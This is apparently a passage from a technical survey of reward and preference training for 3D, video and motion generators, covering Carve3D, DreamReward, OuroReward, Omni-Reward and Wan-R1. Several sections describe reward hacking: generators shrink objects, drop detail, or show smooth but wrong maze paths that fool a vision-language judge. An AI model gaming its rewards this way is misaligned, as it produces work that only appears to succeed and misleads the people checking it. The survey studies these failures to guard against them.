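A more consistent drawback was the loss of variety. Motions for the same prompt became 28% less varied both after DPO on MotionGPT and after MotionRFT on MLD. Tan and colleagues see this as a natural result of following the text more closely. That may be true for a precise prompt, but many different motions fit "a person dances", and an animator may want to choose among them.

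## What did 3D objects require?

Motion data gives the position of every joint in every frame, so a generated motion can be inspected in full. A 3D object has to be right from every side, but people and most reward models evaluate it only through pictures from a few camera positions.

The obvious way to score a 3D object is to average an image reward model's scores across several views, as with the frames of a video, but this can favour a deformed object because no single view shows what's wrong with it. Suppose a generator makes an animal with a face on each side, as DreamFusion sometimes did, and the reward model scores four views of it. Each view shows an appealing face and scores 0.9, so the average is also 0.9. A correct animal might score 0.9 from the front, 0.7 from the left, 0.6 from behind and 0.7 from the right, because the back of a head makes a duller picture. Its average is 0.73,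 so training would favour the deformed animal.

Extra faces are easy to confuse with views that contradict each other. For example, a cup's handle might appear on the right from both the front and the back, which is impossible for a one-handled cup. Such contradictions only occur when a generator draws the views as separate pictures. A mesh or a radiance field is one object, so all its renderings agree. Strictly speaking, multi-view consistency only means that all the views could show the same 3D shape, so an animal with four faces can be consistent. But people who rate consistency in user studies probably mark down extra faces as well.

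### Rewarding views that agree

Many text-to-3D systems first draw several views of an object and then build the object from them. Instant3D, a fine-tuned version of the image generator SDXL, draws four views in a two-by-two grid. A second network, the large reconstruction model (LRM), turns them into a radiance field in a single pass. Instant3D learned what the sides and back of an object look like from renderings of existing 3D models, and this kind of training largely prevents extra faces. But the four views can still be inconsistent in details, such as which way a shopping cart is facing or where an octopus's arms are. The radiance field then comes out blurred or broken, or has floating fragments.

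Training a generator longer on 3D models makes its views of an object agree better, but its outputs also come to resemble the training data and lose variety, texture and realism. The largest public 3D dataset had about 10 million objects, while image generators had learned from 5 billion pictures. To avoid these losses, *Carve3D* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) borrowed from InstructGPT, which followed a light round of supervised training with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs only prompts, because the model learns from its own outputs.

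Their reward measures how well a set of views survives being turned into a 3D object:

1. The generator draws four views for a prompt.
2. LRM builds a radiance field from them.
3. A renderer makes pictures of the radiance field from the same four camera positions.
4. The software crops each original view and its re-rendered counterpart to the object, resizes them and measures how different they look with LPIPS, a network-based measure of visual difference.

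Carve3D builds a 3D object from the generated views, then measures the difference between those views and renderings of the object from the same angles. The reward is minus this difference, which is small when the views agree, because one object can then reproduce all of them. Carve3D uses RLHF's training method, but with this measurement in place of human feedback.

To check the measure, the team took four perfectly consistent renderings of a lion and had an image editor redraw an increasingly large area of one of them. The redrawn paw no longer matched the other views, its shape broke in the reconstruction, and the measured difference rose steadily. Pixel-by-pixel measures rose less smoothly, which makes them harder to learn from when used as rewards.

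Cropping was essential. Without it, the generator learned to shrink the object, because a white background is easy to reproduce. With longer training, it would have drawn only background. For example, if the object fills half of each picture, and the difference is 0.2 inside it and 0 elsewhere, the average difference is 0.1. Shrinking the object to a tenth of the picture lowers the average to 0.02 without making the object any more consistent.

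A subtler form of reward hacking remains. LRM loses some fine detail even when the views are perfect, so a generator can raise its reward by drawing less detail. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model can do this and suggest that a better reconstruction network might solve the problem.

The training method is DDPO with two main changes. The default version of DDPO makes several weight updates from each batch of pictures. In tests with four random seeds, two of these runs failed, whereas all four runs with a single update per batch improved steadily. The other change is to the KL penalty. The divergence from the starting model begins at zero and grows, so a fixed penalty that is right late in training is too weak at the start. Xie and colleagues therefore rescale it in the same way as the reward, by comparing each output's divergence with the average for its prompt:

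$$A = A_{\mathrm{reward}} - 0.2\,A_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

An output whose reward is one standard deviation above average, but whose divergence is two standard deviations above average, gets a combined advantage of 0.6. Penalizing divergence this way slowed the drift without slowing the rise in reward. When the divergence was high, the model drew a pug without a body. The reward kept rising as training continued, even as the pictures got worse, so the team stopped training once the divergence reached a limit they had set by looking at samples.

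Training used only 30 prompts. ChatGPT wrote new prompts similar to the ones Instant3D handled worst, and the team kept those with the lowest rewards, since easy prompts left little to improve. A run took 16.5 hours on 48 GPUs. On more than 400 new prompts, the average difference fell from 0.089 to 0.061. Giving Instant3D ten times its original amount of supervised training lowered the difference only to 0.069 and visibly reduced detail and variety.

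Those figures come from the same measure used as the reward, so a small user study is more useful. Fifteen people compared outputs for 20 prompts, and 68% of their answers favoured the trained model for consistency. They split about evenly on which model matched the prompt better. *Efficient 3D Content Reconstruction and Generation* (2026) restates the conclusion that a multi-view generator needs both supervised training and reinforcement learning. The evidence supports this for Instant3D, the only generator the team trained.

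Carve3D's reward can't be relied on to remove extra faces, because a radiance field with four faces could reproduce four front views quite well. Removing them reliably requires a judge who knows what the object, such as a dog, should look like from behind.

### Judges who see several sides

In *DreamReward* (March 2024), Ye, Liu and colleagues trained such a judge on human preferences. They selected 5,000 varied prompts from a collection of captions for 3D models and generated the objects with MVDream, which draws several views at once. After they removed prompts whose objects had mostly collapsed, 2,530 remained, with 4 to 10 objects each, which gave 25,304 pairs.

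Annotators rated each object in a pair from 1 to 6 for text match, overall quality and multi-view consistency, instead of choosing between the two directly. The average of the three ratings determined an object's rank, so one rated 6, 6 and 3 ranks level with one rated 5 on all three. High ratings for text match and overall quality can therefore make up for poor consistency, and the labels pass on a weaker version of the problem with averaging.

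The reward model, Reward3D, starts from ImageReward and takes as input a set of views of an object with their camera positions. It learns from the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. It overfitted quickly, so Ye and colleagues froze most of its layers. In two test cases, they replaced one view of an object with a wrong picture, which created a mismatch in one case and added an extra face in the other. The score fell both times.

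They then used Reward3D inside DreamFusion's loop. Each round renders four views, adds noise, and has MVDream predict the noise. Reward3D scores the resulting guess at the clean views, $\hat{x}_0$, and its gradient corrects the update:

$$\nabla_\psi\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[w(t)\Big(\hat\epsilon(x_t;c,t)-\lambda\,\frac{\partial r(c,\hat x_0)}{\partial x}-\epsilon\Big)\frac{\partial x}{\partial\psi}\right]$$

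Without the middle term, this is DreamFusion's update. Suppose MVDream predicts the noise at some pixel exactly, so DreamFusion's update would not change that pixel. If the reward would rise by 0.5 per unit of brightness and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the bracket becomes -0.1 and the object gets slightly brighter there. The reward applies only at low noise levels, where the guess is good enough to judge, and its weight increases over time. The last 200 rounds use the reward alone.

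Like DreamDPO, this method improves one object at a time and leaves the generator unchanged. Making an object takes about 40 minutes, roughly as long as with MVDream, and improving a finished object takes two minutes. Ye and colleagues argue that tuning the generator instead would take far more computation than it does for images, because making one 3D object often takes over 1,000 denoising steps.

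In a user study, 30 people rated objects for 20 prompts on a scale of 1 to 6:

| Method | Text match | Quality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamFusion | 2.65 | 1.95 | 2.95 |
| MVDream | 3.88 | 4.40 | 5.38 |
| DreamReward | 4.88 | 5.03 | 5.30 |

DreamReward clearly improved text match and quality, but not consistency. MVDream, which learned from renderings of 3D models, was already more consistent than DreamFusion. Its consistency score was near the top of the scale, so the study doesn't rule out that the method could make weaker generators more consistent. Ye and colleagues also applied the method to DreamFusion with an ordinary image generator, but they show only examples.

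Reward3D ranked five older methods in the same order as human judges, while ImageReward swapped two pairs of adjacent methods. With only five methods to rank, this is weak evidence that Reward3D is better. DreamReward's very high scores on Reward3D and ImageReward are even weaker evidence of its quality, because it used Reward3D as its training reward, and Reward3D was developed from ImageReward.

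In *DreamAlign* (AAAI 2025), about a year after DreamReward, Liu, Ma and Fang dropped the reward model and applied Diffusion-DPO to sets of four views. They kept fewer than 400 high-quality objects from the same collection of captions. A language model that accepts images rewrote each caption in two or three ways with different details, and a multi-view generator made images from the rewritten captions. Ten computer vision researchers scored these images from 0 to 7 for text match, consistency and aesthetics, and the scores determined the rankings. The resulting dataset had about 1,300 entries.

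A dataset that small can't cover much of what people like in 3D objects. DreamAlign therefore also trained on Pick-a-Pic, a far larger dataset of comparisons between 2D images. As a result, it's unclear how much the model learned from the 3D labels.

To make an object, DreamAlign changes DreamFusion's loop again. If $\hat\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise predicted by the tuned generator and $\hat\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the noise predicted by the original, the update is

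$$\nabla_\psi\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\frac{2\sigma_t}{\alpha_t}\big(\hat\epsilon_\theta-\hat\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\frac{\partial x}{\partial\psi}\right]$$

The object changes only where the two generators differ, becoming more like what the tuned one would produce. The preferences therefore affect the object through this difference, without a separate score.

DreamAlign raised a measure of consistency between neighbouring views from 73.1 to 78.3, compared with 81.3 for real 3D models. The measure compares the views with CLIP, so it would probably give a high score to an animal with four identical faces, because all its views look alike. The tuned generator also scored higher than real models on text match and ImageReward, so those scores are limited measures of realism. In a user study with 30 prompts, the participants, again ten computer vision researchers, preferred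 DreamAlign to the older methods in 69% of responses and chose it for text match in 60%. The study didn't include DreamReward.

MVReward, from late 2024, collected about 16,000 expert comparisons of multi-view pictures and trained a reward model on them. It deals with generators that start from a picture of an object instead of a text prompt. All three datasets are small by the standards of image generation, and people had to look at several pictures for each label.

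### Borrowing rewards from images

Image reward models already exist and were trained on far more human judgements than 3D reward models. Using them is less risky when another part of the reward checks that the views of an object are consistent with each other.

*Text-to-3D by Stitching a Multi-view Reconstruction Network to a Video Generator* (Narnhofer, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) uses this combination in a system called VIST3A. A video in which the camera moves through a still scene is a set of views, which a network trained for 3D reconstruction can turn into a 3D scene. VIST3A feeds the video generator's compressed video directly into the middle of the reconstruction network. To choose where to connect them, Narnhofer and colleagues find the layer whose internal values a simple linear formula can best predict from the compressed video. They cut the network there, discard the first part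 and attach the rest to the video generator. They then train the combined system a little further so that the two parts work together.

The generator still has to learn to produce compressed video that the attached network can turn into a good scene. For this, VIST3A uses a reward with three parts:

- CLIP and HPSv2 score the ordinary video frames.
- The same two models score pictures of the 3D scene.
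- A consistency term compares the frames with pictures of the scene from the same camera positions.

If $x_k$ is frame $k$, $\hat{x}_k$ is the matching picture of the scene, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights, the consistency term has the form

$$r_{\mathrm{cons}}=-\sum_k\Big(\lambda_1\,\|x_k-\hat x_k\|_1+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x_k,\hat x_k)\Big)$$

The first distance adds up the differences in pixel values, and the second measures how different the pictures look. This reward is close to Carve3D's, but VIST3A passes the reward's gradient back into the generator, whereas Carve3D uses only the score. As in Carve3D, the generator can raise the reward by drawing less detail so that the two pictures match. HPSv2 probably helps to prevent this, since training on it tends to add detail.

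None of the three parts of VIST3A's reward encourages showing the scene from new angles. A camera that barely moves would make consistency easier to achieve, much as a still clip avoids visible faults in video. But VIST3A also keeps the ordinary training loss on real multi-view images, which should discourage such limited camera movement.

To avoid exploding gradients like DRaFT's, VIST3A treats the network's input at each denoising step as fixed. In the usual flow-matching sampler, each step subtracts a small multiple of the predicted velocity from the current state. With the network's input fixed, a change in the state carries over to the next step unchanged, so each factor in the product from the DRaFT equation is 1 and early steps can receive a usable gradient. To save compute, training also runs fewer steps than normal generation and passes gradients back through a random selection of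 them.

Narnhofer and colleagues report that every pairing of video generator and reconstruction network they tried in VIST3A clearly outperformed earlier systems that turn text directly into 3D Gaussians. Both the reward and the better reconstruction network contribute to that lead.

Nabla-R2D3, also from 2025, applies image rewards to generators that produce 3D data directly. It renders the object, computes the reward gradient from the image, and trains the generator to match that gradient while staying close to its original behaviour. Nabla-R2D3 reports higher rewards and less forgetting than plain reward-gradient training. Because every view is rendered from the same 3D object, the views can't contradict each other, so a consistency term like VIST3A's would add little. But an image reward that scores one view at a time can still favour objects with extra faces.

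### One reward at a time

Generators that produce 3D data directly have become good enough to train with the newer policy-gradient methods. *Are We Ready for RL in Text-to-3D Generation?* (2026) studied this for a model that generates 3D objects as tokens, and reports that rewards based on human preference were crucial. Its system, AR3D-R1, uses Hi-GRPO, a version of GRPO. In *OuroReward*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe Hi-GRPO as moving from an object's global properties to its local ones, with separate rewards for each.

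OuroReward, from October 2026, takes the idea of an order further. It starts with four rewards, for text match, geometry, texture and overall quality. The usual method averages them, but some call for different changes to the generator. When Cui and colleagues trained TRELLIS, a flow-matching 3D generator, on the averaged reward, the updates for text match and overall quality had a similarity of 0.73 on a scale from -1 to 1, while those for geometry and texture had a similarity of only 0.31. This may be because a generator can paint a groove onto a flat surface instead of modelling it, which improves the picture but not the shape.

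OuroReward trains mostly on one reward at a time and works out the order in advance:

1. Make four short trial runs from the same starting model, each with a different reward.
2. For each pair of rewards, measure how similar their updates are and whether the two scores tend to rise and fall together. Average the two figures.
3. Arrange the four rewards in a circle so that neighbours agree as much as possible. There are only six possible circles, so the software can check them all.
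4. Start with the reward that agrees best with the other three.

The result was overall quality, text match, geometry and then texture. The change from one reward to the next is gradual. If $R_k$ is the current reward, the model trains on

$$R = H_k R_k + (1-H_k)\,R_{k+1}$$

where $H_k$ estimates how much room for improvement is left, on a scale from 0 to 1. At $H_k=0.6$, the current reward gets 60% of the weight and the next one 40%. When $H_k$ stops changing, the next reward takes over. After texture, training returns to overall quality and stays there.

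Cui and colleagues compared several orders on TRELLIS, using DiffusionNFT for training. The rewards came from Rank2Score, which predicts human ratings from renderings. This training did not use ImageReward or Uni3D.

| How training combined the rewards | Rank2Score | ImageReward | Uni3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.713 | 0.362 | 0.254 |
| Average of all four | 4.374 | 0.567 | 0.258 |
| FocalReward (average with changing weights) | 4.410 | 0.582 | 0.259 |
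| Texture, geometry, text match, overall | 4.361 | 0.501 | 0.253 |
| Overall, geometry, text match, texture | 4.435 | 0.596 | 0.260 |
| Text match, geometry, texture, overall | 4.469 | 0.613 | 0.259 |
| Overall, text match, texture, geometry | 4.482 | 0.629 | 0.264 |
| Overall, text match, geometry, texture (chosen) | 4.525 | 0.678 | 0.267 |

Training on rewards in sequence isn't enough by itself, because the reverse of the chosen order did worse than the plain average. That may be due to which reward comes last rather than to conflict between neighbouring rewards. The schedule ends by returning to its first reward, so the reverse order finishes on texture and the chosen one on overall quality. All the comparisons are between single figures without error margins, and some of the gaps are small.

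The system also chooses its prompts by testing 800 candidates with little compute and training on the 200 that best combine medium difficulty with clear differences between the outputs. It chooses again after five training steps. Large differences matter because GRPO and DiffusionNFT learn by comparing outputs within a group. With random prompts and averaged rewards, the system's Rank2Score was 4.253. Prompt selection alone raised it to 4.374, the reward schedule alone to 4.496, and both together to 4.525. Carve3D chose prompts differently, picking those on which its model did worst.

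Ten people also ranked objects for 300 prompts. With Rank2Score as the reward on TRELLIS, the full system with DiffusionNFT came first 65% of the time, and the full system with GRPO 32%. DiffusionNFT and GRPO without the additions shared the remaining 3%. This is strong evidence for the full system, but the study didn't test the schedule without the prompt selection.

The choice of reward model also mattered. The table shows the full system's results after training with each of four reward models. Qwen3-VL is a general vision-language model, and HyperScore, like Rank2Score, predicts human ratings from renderings.

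| Score | No training | Trained on Uni3D | Trained on Qwen3-VL | Trained on HyperScore | Trained on Rank2Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni3D | 0.254 | 0.540 | 0.263 | 0.266 | 0.267 |
| Qwen3-VL | 6.483 | 6.501 | 7.851 | 6.835 | 6.982 |
| HyperScore | 3.466 | 3.578 | 3.637 | 4.483 | 3.654 |
| Rank2Score | 3.713 | 3.732 | 3.870 | 3.937 | 4.525 |

Each reward raised its own score most, which suggests some reward hacking in every case. Training on Uni3D more than doubled the Uni3D score and barely changed the others. Rank2Score produced the largest gains on the three scores it wasn't training for. Members of the same team developed both HyperScore and Rank2Score, so an independent comparison would be useful.

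### What a good picture leaves out

Uni3D did poorly even though it is the only one of the four that works on the 3D data itself, as a cloud of points. It measures how well a shape matches a text, not what people prefer. DreamCS, from 2025, tries to learn preferences directly from 3D data. Its reward model trains on whole meshes that a language model labelled as good or bad and people then checked. Because each mesh has its own label, DreamCS doesn't need two versions of the same object. The reward then guides a loop like DreamFusion's, and DreamCS reports better geometry than with rewards based on pictures.

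One reason to judge the mesh is that pictures can miss parts of an object. DreamAlign's training pictures are taken from 0 to 30 degrees above the horizontal, so they never show an object from below. Carve3D compares pictures from the same four positions that the generator drew, so it doesn't directly measure faults that appear only in between. More camera positions would solve both problems, but they still wouldn't show enclosed spaces. A wardrobe with closed doors looks the same whether it is hollow or solid, which matters to an animator who wants to open the doors.

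A good picture also shows little about how easy an object is to edit. Two meshes can look identical even if one has neat rows of polygons and the other has a tangle that tears when an artist bends it. Pictures that show only the finished surface hide this difference, so DeepMesh had volunteers judge the arrangement of triangles. Lighting causes a similar problem. In one of MVDream's outputs, a teddy bear has a shadow painted onto its back. It could pass for a real shadow under the original light, but it would stay there if an artist moved the light. Liu and colleagues show examples from DreamAlign without such shadows, but don't measure how often the shadows occur.

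Pictures also don't show whether an object would stand up. An object resting on level ground tips over if its centre of mass isn't above the area between its points of contact. Suppose a toy horse's front hooves reach 5 cm in front of its middle. The horse stands if its centre of mass is 4 cm in front of the middle, but falls forward if a slightly heavier head moves the centre of mass to 6 cm. The two horses would look almost the same, so a judge comparing pictures would have no reason to prefer the one that stands.

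Direct Simulation Optimization (DSO) addresses this with a physics simulator, which places each generated object under gravity and records whether it stays upright. The results become training labels, either as preference pairs for DPO or, in a variant, as labels for individual objects. The simulator doesn't have to be differentiable because training uses only its results. The developers report that the tuned generator produced stable objects more often and much faster than methods that correct each object after generating it.

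This reward is verifiable and needs no human labels or ground-truth 3D models. But computing it requires an assumption about what the object is made of, because a surface doesn't determine where the weight lies. A horse that stands when solid may fall over when hollow. The reward also covers only balance, so a horse with a thick slab under its hooves would pass easily. Training therefore also needs something to keep the generator close to the prompt, such as the reference model in DPO or an additional reward for text match.

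## Why do preference signals differ between kinds of output?

Rewards for generative models come partly from automated tests and partly from people, and the balance depends on the kind of output. For example, a simulator can test whether a toy horse stays upright, but not whether anyone likes it. How much of the output people see and which questions they answer about it also vary between kinds of output.

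The table compares text, video, human motion and 3D on five points. The rule for text comes from DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and trained largely on problems whose answers software can check.

| | Text | Video | Human motion | 3D objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge sees | The whole answer | The whole clip (people) or sampled frames (most reward models) | An animated figure | Pictures from a few camera positions |
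| Qualities rated separately | Usually none, only an overall ranking | Visual quality, motion quality, text match | One question per dataset: text match or naturalness | Text match, overall quality, multi-view consistency |
| Agreement between judges | About 73% | No comparable figure | 84% on text match, about 90% on naturalness | No comparable figure |
| Human labels | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | 182,000 pairs | 3,528 pairs for text match, 52,563 for naturalness | 25,304 pairs |
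| What a rule can check | Answers to maths problems, computer code | Whether a robot's actions obey the rules of a task | Sliding or floating feet | Balance, in a simulator |
| Sources | Ouyang and colleagues; DeepSeek-R1 | Liu and colleagues (VideoReward); Ni and colleagues (CreFlow) | Sheng and colleagues; *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions*; Tan and colleagues | Ye and colleagues (DreamReward); the developers of DSO |

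The label counts are hard to compare because one human decision can produce several pairs. In MotionPercept, the larger motion dataset, annotators picked the best of four motions, so each question gave about three pairs. The InstructGPT rankings contain at least 198,000 pairs, more than VideoReward's dataset. The 3D pairs cover only 2,530 prompts.

### What a single rating leaves out

InstructGPT's labellers ranked outputs overall and marked particular faults, such as invented facts, but the reward model learned only from the rankings. Datasets of videos and 3D objects more often include separate ratings for different qualities, because these outputs can be excellent in one respect and poor in another. For example, Cui and colleagues report that after GRPO training, the 3D generator Hunyuan3D-2.1 matched the prompt "A stool beside a wooden table" better, but the stool's legs were broken.

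They also measured how often two scores moved in opposite directions from one training step to the next. During training on the average of four rewards, this became more common between geometry and texture, and less common between text match and overall quality. An overall rating would hide the growing conflict between geometry and texture.

Separate ratings still don't show what was wrong with a clip that scored 2 out of 5 for motion. LiFT, a video project from 2024, therefore had annotators explain their ratings. *Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding* (2026) reports that LiFT's dataset has 10,000 human annotations, each with a numerical rating and a written reason. LiFT used them to train a 13-billion-parameter vision-language model, whose scores set each clip's weight in fine-tuning the video generator. VisionReward instead gets extra detail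 from 2 million yes-or-no answers about 33,000 videos.

LiFT reports that training its reward model on the reasons for ratings as well as the ratings themselves raised its accuracy from 87.06% to 93.55%. This halved the number of errors, a large gain for a dataset of this size. The result can't be compared directly with that of VideoReward, which picked the preferred clip 73.6% of the time on modern videos, because the two figures come from different tests.

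### How often people agree

If two people often disagree about which output is better, a reward model can't agree with both. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a separate group who hadn't labelled the training data agreed about 77% of the time. The rate was about 65% for the pictures in ImageReward. The rates for motion are higher, and nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for video or 3D.

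It would be a mistake to conclude that people agree most about motion and least about pictures. One reason is that the chance of agreeing by luck depends on the number of options. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, a common correction is

$$\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

With two equally popular options, chance agreement is 50%, so an observed agreement rate of 70% becomes 0.4 after correcting for chance. With four such options, chance agreement is 25%, and the same 70% becomes 0.6. InstructGPT's agreement figure is for choosing the better of two answers, while MotionPercept's questions had six possible answers.

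Agreement also depends on which pairs people compare. They agree more when choosing between a good clip and a broken one than between two good clips, so a dataset from a weak generator can have high agreement. The questions also differ, and MotionPercept's strict instructions left less to personal taste. The 84% for text match in motion comes from only 50 pairs, so its margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way.

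A fair comparison would use the same procedure for every kind of output. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026) comes closest, but it measures how often an AI judge agrees with people on whether an output is correct, not on which of two outputs is better. The judge agreed with people on 74.4% of videos, 70.9% of texts and 66.5% of images. With 519 judgements for text and 415 for images, the difference between those two could be due to chance. Overall agreement was 70.8%, almost the same as for text alone, but after correction for chance it was 0.41 overall and 0.34 for text. Similar raw rates can therefore hide different levels of chance-corrected agreement, even within one study.

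These results give no evidence that correctness is harder to judge in video than in text. But the judge was a Gemini model, and more of the outputs came from Gemini models than from any other family, so its judgments may have been biased towards those outputs.

### Omni-Reward: one test for nine tasks

Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, built a test of reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D, but not human motion. It has 3,725 human-labelled preference pairs from nine tasks. Four tasks involve writing text, either from a text prompt alone or about an image, a video or a sound. The other five involve generating images, video, audio or 3D objects, or editing an image.

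Each entry contains a prompt, two outputs and a written criterion. For one pair of 3D swords, the criterion was whether the parts were joined in a way that would work in a real weapon. Annotators marked one output as better on that criterion or called the two equal. The judge receives the same information and has to give the same answer as the annotators.

Three computer science doctoral students on the research team labelled the samples. They discarded 23% because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because they disagreed about the answer. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.701, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper gives a single figure for all nine tasks, so we can't tell whether they agreed less about 3D than about text. Removing disputed pairs also makes the test easier than judging ordinary outputs.

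The table shows accuracy on each task. The averages cover 35 existing judges, except for the two audio tasks, which only six could attempt.

| Task | Pairs | Average, ties allowed | Average, ties left out | GPT-4o, ties allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from text | 417 | 67.3% | 78.4% | 78.2% |
| Text about an image | 528 | 55.5% | 68.6% | 61.7% |
| Text about a video | 443 | 63.0% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
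| Text about a sound | 357 | 59.7% | 66.4% | 62.8% |
| Image generation | 509 | 55.3% | 64.6% | 59.3% |
| Video generation | 529 | 55.6% | 66.6% | 65.0% |
| Audio generation | 411 | 34.8% | 52.6% | 44.5% |
| 3D generation | 302 | 54.0% | 63.5% | 70.9% |
| Image editing | 229 | 48.6% | 58.1% | 69.9% |

Jin and colleagues list 3D among the tasks on which existing judges do especially poorly. The average scores support this only weakly, since the average for 3D is about one point below the average for images. The stronger judges did better on 3D than on images. GPT-4o scored 70.9% on 3D and 59.3% on images, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best judge overall, scored 68.5% on 3D and 61.7% on images. Small models lower the 3D average, and one scored only 24.2%.

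The 3D result is also weak evidence about judging 3D data, because the judges saw each object as a set of rendered views and so were comparing pictures. All of the objects came from one generator, MVDream, so the result may not apply to objects with other kinds of faults.

### Does skill at judging carry over?

Judges that did well on one generation task tended to do well on others. For images, video and 3D, the correlations between tasks were mostly between 0.7 and 0.8, where 1 would mean that judges' accuracy on one task perfectly predicted their accuracy on another. Part of the correlation probably reflects general ability, since a large model is likely to beat a small one from the same family on everything.

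A training experiment provides better evidence. Jin and colleagues trained the same model, MiniCPM-o-2.6, on different parts of a dataset of preference pairs. None of the pairs involved 3D objects. These are the results with ties left out:

| Training data | Text | Images | Video | 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 58.5% | 61.2% | 54.9% |
| Text only | 85.3% | 51.5% | 49.8% | 56.1% |
| Images and video | 59.8% | 67.8% | 73.6% | 77.3% |
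| Everything | 85.8% | 67.1% | 72.8% | 77.7% |

Training the model to judge images and video raised its accuracy on 3D by 22 points, almost as much as training on the whole dataset did. Training it to judge text hardly helped with 3D and made it worse at judging images and video. Training on images and video also made it worse at judging text. Judgement therefore transferred well between outputs the model saw as pictures, but poorly between pictures and text. A judge that works directly on meshes or joint positions might not benefit in the same way from training on images and video.

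PickScore, which was trained only on images, judged 76.0% of the video pairs correctly when ties were excluded, about level with GPT-4o's 73.2%. This doesn't show that image models are adequate judges of video, because the clips came from early generators such as ModelScope and VideoCrafter2. VideoScore also did well on early clips but fell to chance on newer ones.

The dataset shows how scarce video labels were. It has about 74,000 pairs of texts and 70,000 pairs of generated images, but fewer than 12,000 pairs of videos, 10,000 of which come from VideoDPO and have automatic labels.

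### Scores, criteria and newer judges

Most of the judges in the test compared two outputs side by side, but GRPO needs a separate score for each output. When Jin and colleagues had general models score outputs one at a time and then compared the scores, accuracy fell by 18 to 29 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 71.6% to 53.3%, averaged over the versions with and without ties. A model that seems reliable when comparing outputs can therefore still provide a poor reward for GRPO.

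Even when given written criteria, the judges still partly followed their own preferences. Jin and colleagues recorded which output each judge preferred without any criterion, then separated the cases where the criterion favored the other output. Accuracy in those cases was lower by an average of 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Giving a judge explicit criteria can still improve its accuracy. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that a list of criteria raised a Qwen3-VL model's average accuracy on several benchmarks from 71.7% to 74.8%. Telling it to reason step by step didn't consistently help. Jin and colleagues found that reasoning helped weaker judges but did little for stronger ones and sometimes made them slightly worse. LiFT's gain therefore probably came from the annotators' reasons in the training data, not just from having the model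 write out an explanation.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now old models, and newer ones judge images considerably better. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an average of 59.7% for GPT-4o, while *MJ1* (2026) reports 70.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4% on judging images generated from text. The benchmark also covers image editing, mixed text and images, and reasoning, but not video, motion or 3D generation, so it can't show whether judges of those outputs have improved as much.

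### What a rule has to measure

Software can check some qualities of an output without a judge. When DeepSeek-R1 was trained on maths problems with known answers, it had to put its final answer in a fixed format so that software could compare it with the correct one. For programming problems, software ran the code on test cases. DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had found such models prone to reward hacking in large-scale training.

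An image has to be interpreted before a rule can check it. GenEval's object counts depend on a learned detector, which makes mistakes. Video also requires tracking objects from frame to frame. A generator can raise its reward by fooling the detector or tracker, even if the rule applied to their output is perfect.

Motion and 3D are closer to text in this respect. A motion file lists the position of each joint, so a program can directly calculate how far a foot slid. A mesh lists its corners, so a simulator can place the object on a floor. But these files lack physical details such as an object's weight or a body's muscles. Researchers could reward a motion generator when a simulated body manages to reproduce its motion, but a failure might only mean that the program controlling the body wasn't good enough.

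### Mazes in video

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-R1*, tested rule-based rewards on video tasks with a known solution. The generator receives a picture of a maze and makes a video of a ball or other marker travelling from start to goal. A tracker finds the marker in every frame, and a program compares its path with the shortest correct one. The reward is

$$R=0.3\,R_{\mathrm{exact}}+0.5\,R_{\mathrm{steps}}+0.2\,R_{\mathrm{maze}}$$

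$R_{\mathrm{exact}}$ is 1 if the whole path is correct and 0 otherwise. $R_{\mathrm{steps}}$ is the share of the path completed before the first mistake. $R_{\mathrm{maze}}$ is the share of the background that stays the same during the video. Suppose the correct path has 10 steps, the marker goes wrong after six, and 95% of the background stays the same. The reward is 0 + 0.30 + 0.19 = 0.49.

Each part of the reward prevents a different failure. With $R_{\mathrm{exact}}$ alone, almost every video scored 0 early in training, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose rewards are all equal. Rewarding any path that reached the goal produced long detours. Without $R_{\mathrm{maze}}$, the generator could make walls disappear in later frames and move the marker straight through where they had been.

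In another experiment, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL served as a learned judge of whether each video solved the maze. The generator learned to show the marker moving smoothly and purposefully along wrong paths, and the judge gave these videos high scores. This is a particularly clear case of reward hacking, because the correct answer was known and the judge's mistake was easy to see.

The starting model, Wan2.2 with 5 billion parameters, almost never solved a maze, so it first needed supervised training on example solutions. GRPO with the rule-based reward then changed the share of exactly correct paths as follows:

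| Type of maze | After supervised training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | 33.3% | 61.1% |
| Irregular, with curved paths | 56.9% | 47.9% |
| Field with traps | 38.9% | 90.3% |
| 3D maze | 65.3% | 94.4% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 4.2% | 30.6% |

Results on the irregular mazes got worse, although Liu and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. On Sokoban, the share of the background that stayed the same fell from 94.1% to 73.0%, even though the reward included this measure. The generator may have gained more reward from moving the boxes correctly than it lost by damaging the scene, because $R_{\mathrm{maze}}$ has the smallest weight.

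The evidence on mazes with unfamiliar textures is mixed too. Accuracy in the 3D mazes stayed high, but in the field with traps the model reached the goal only 1.4% of the time, compared with 38.9% after supervised training on one of the textures. These results may be unreliable, because the paper lists identical scores for two unfamiliar textures on every measure after GRPO, which suggests a copying error.

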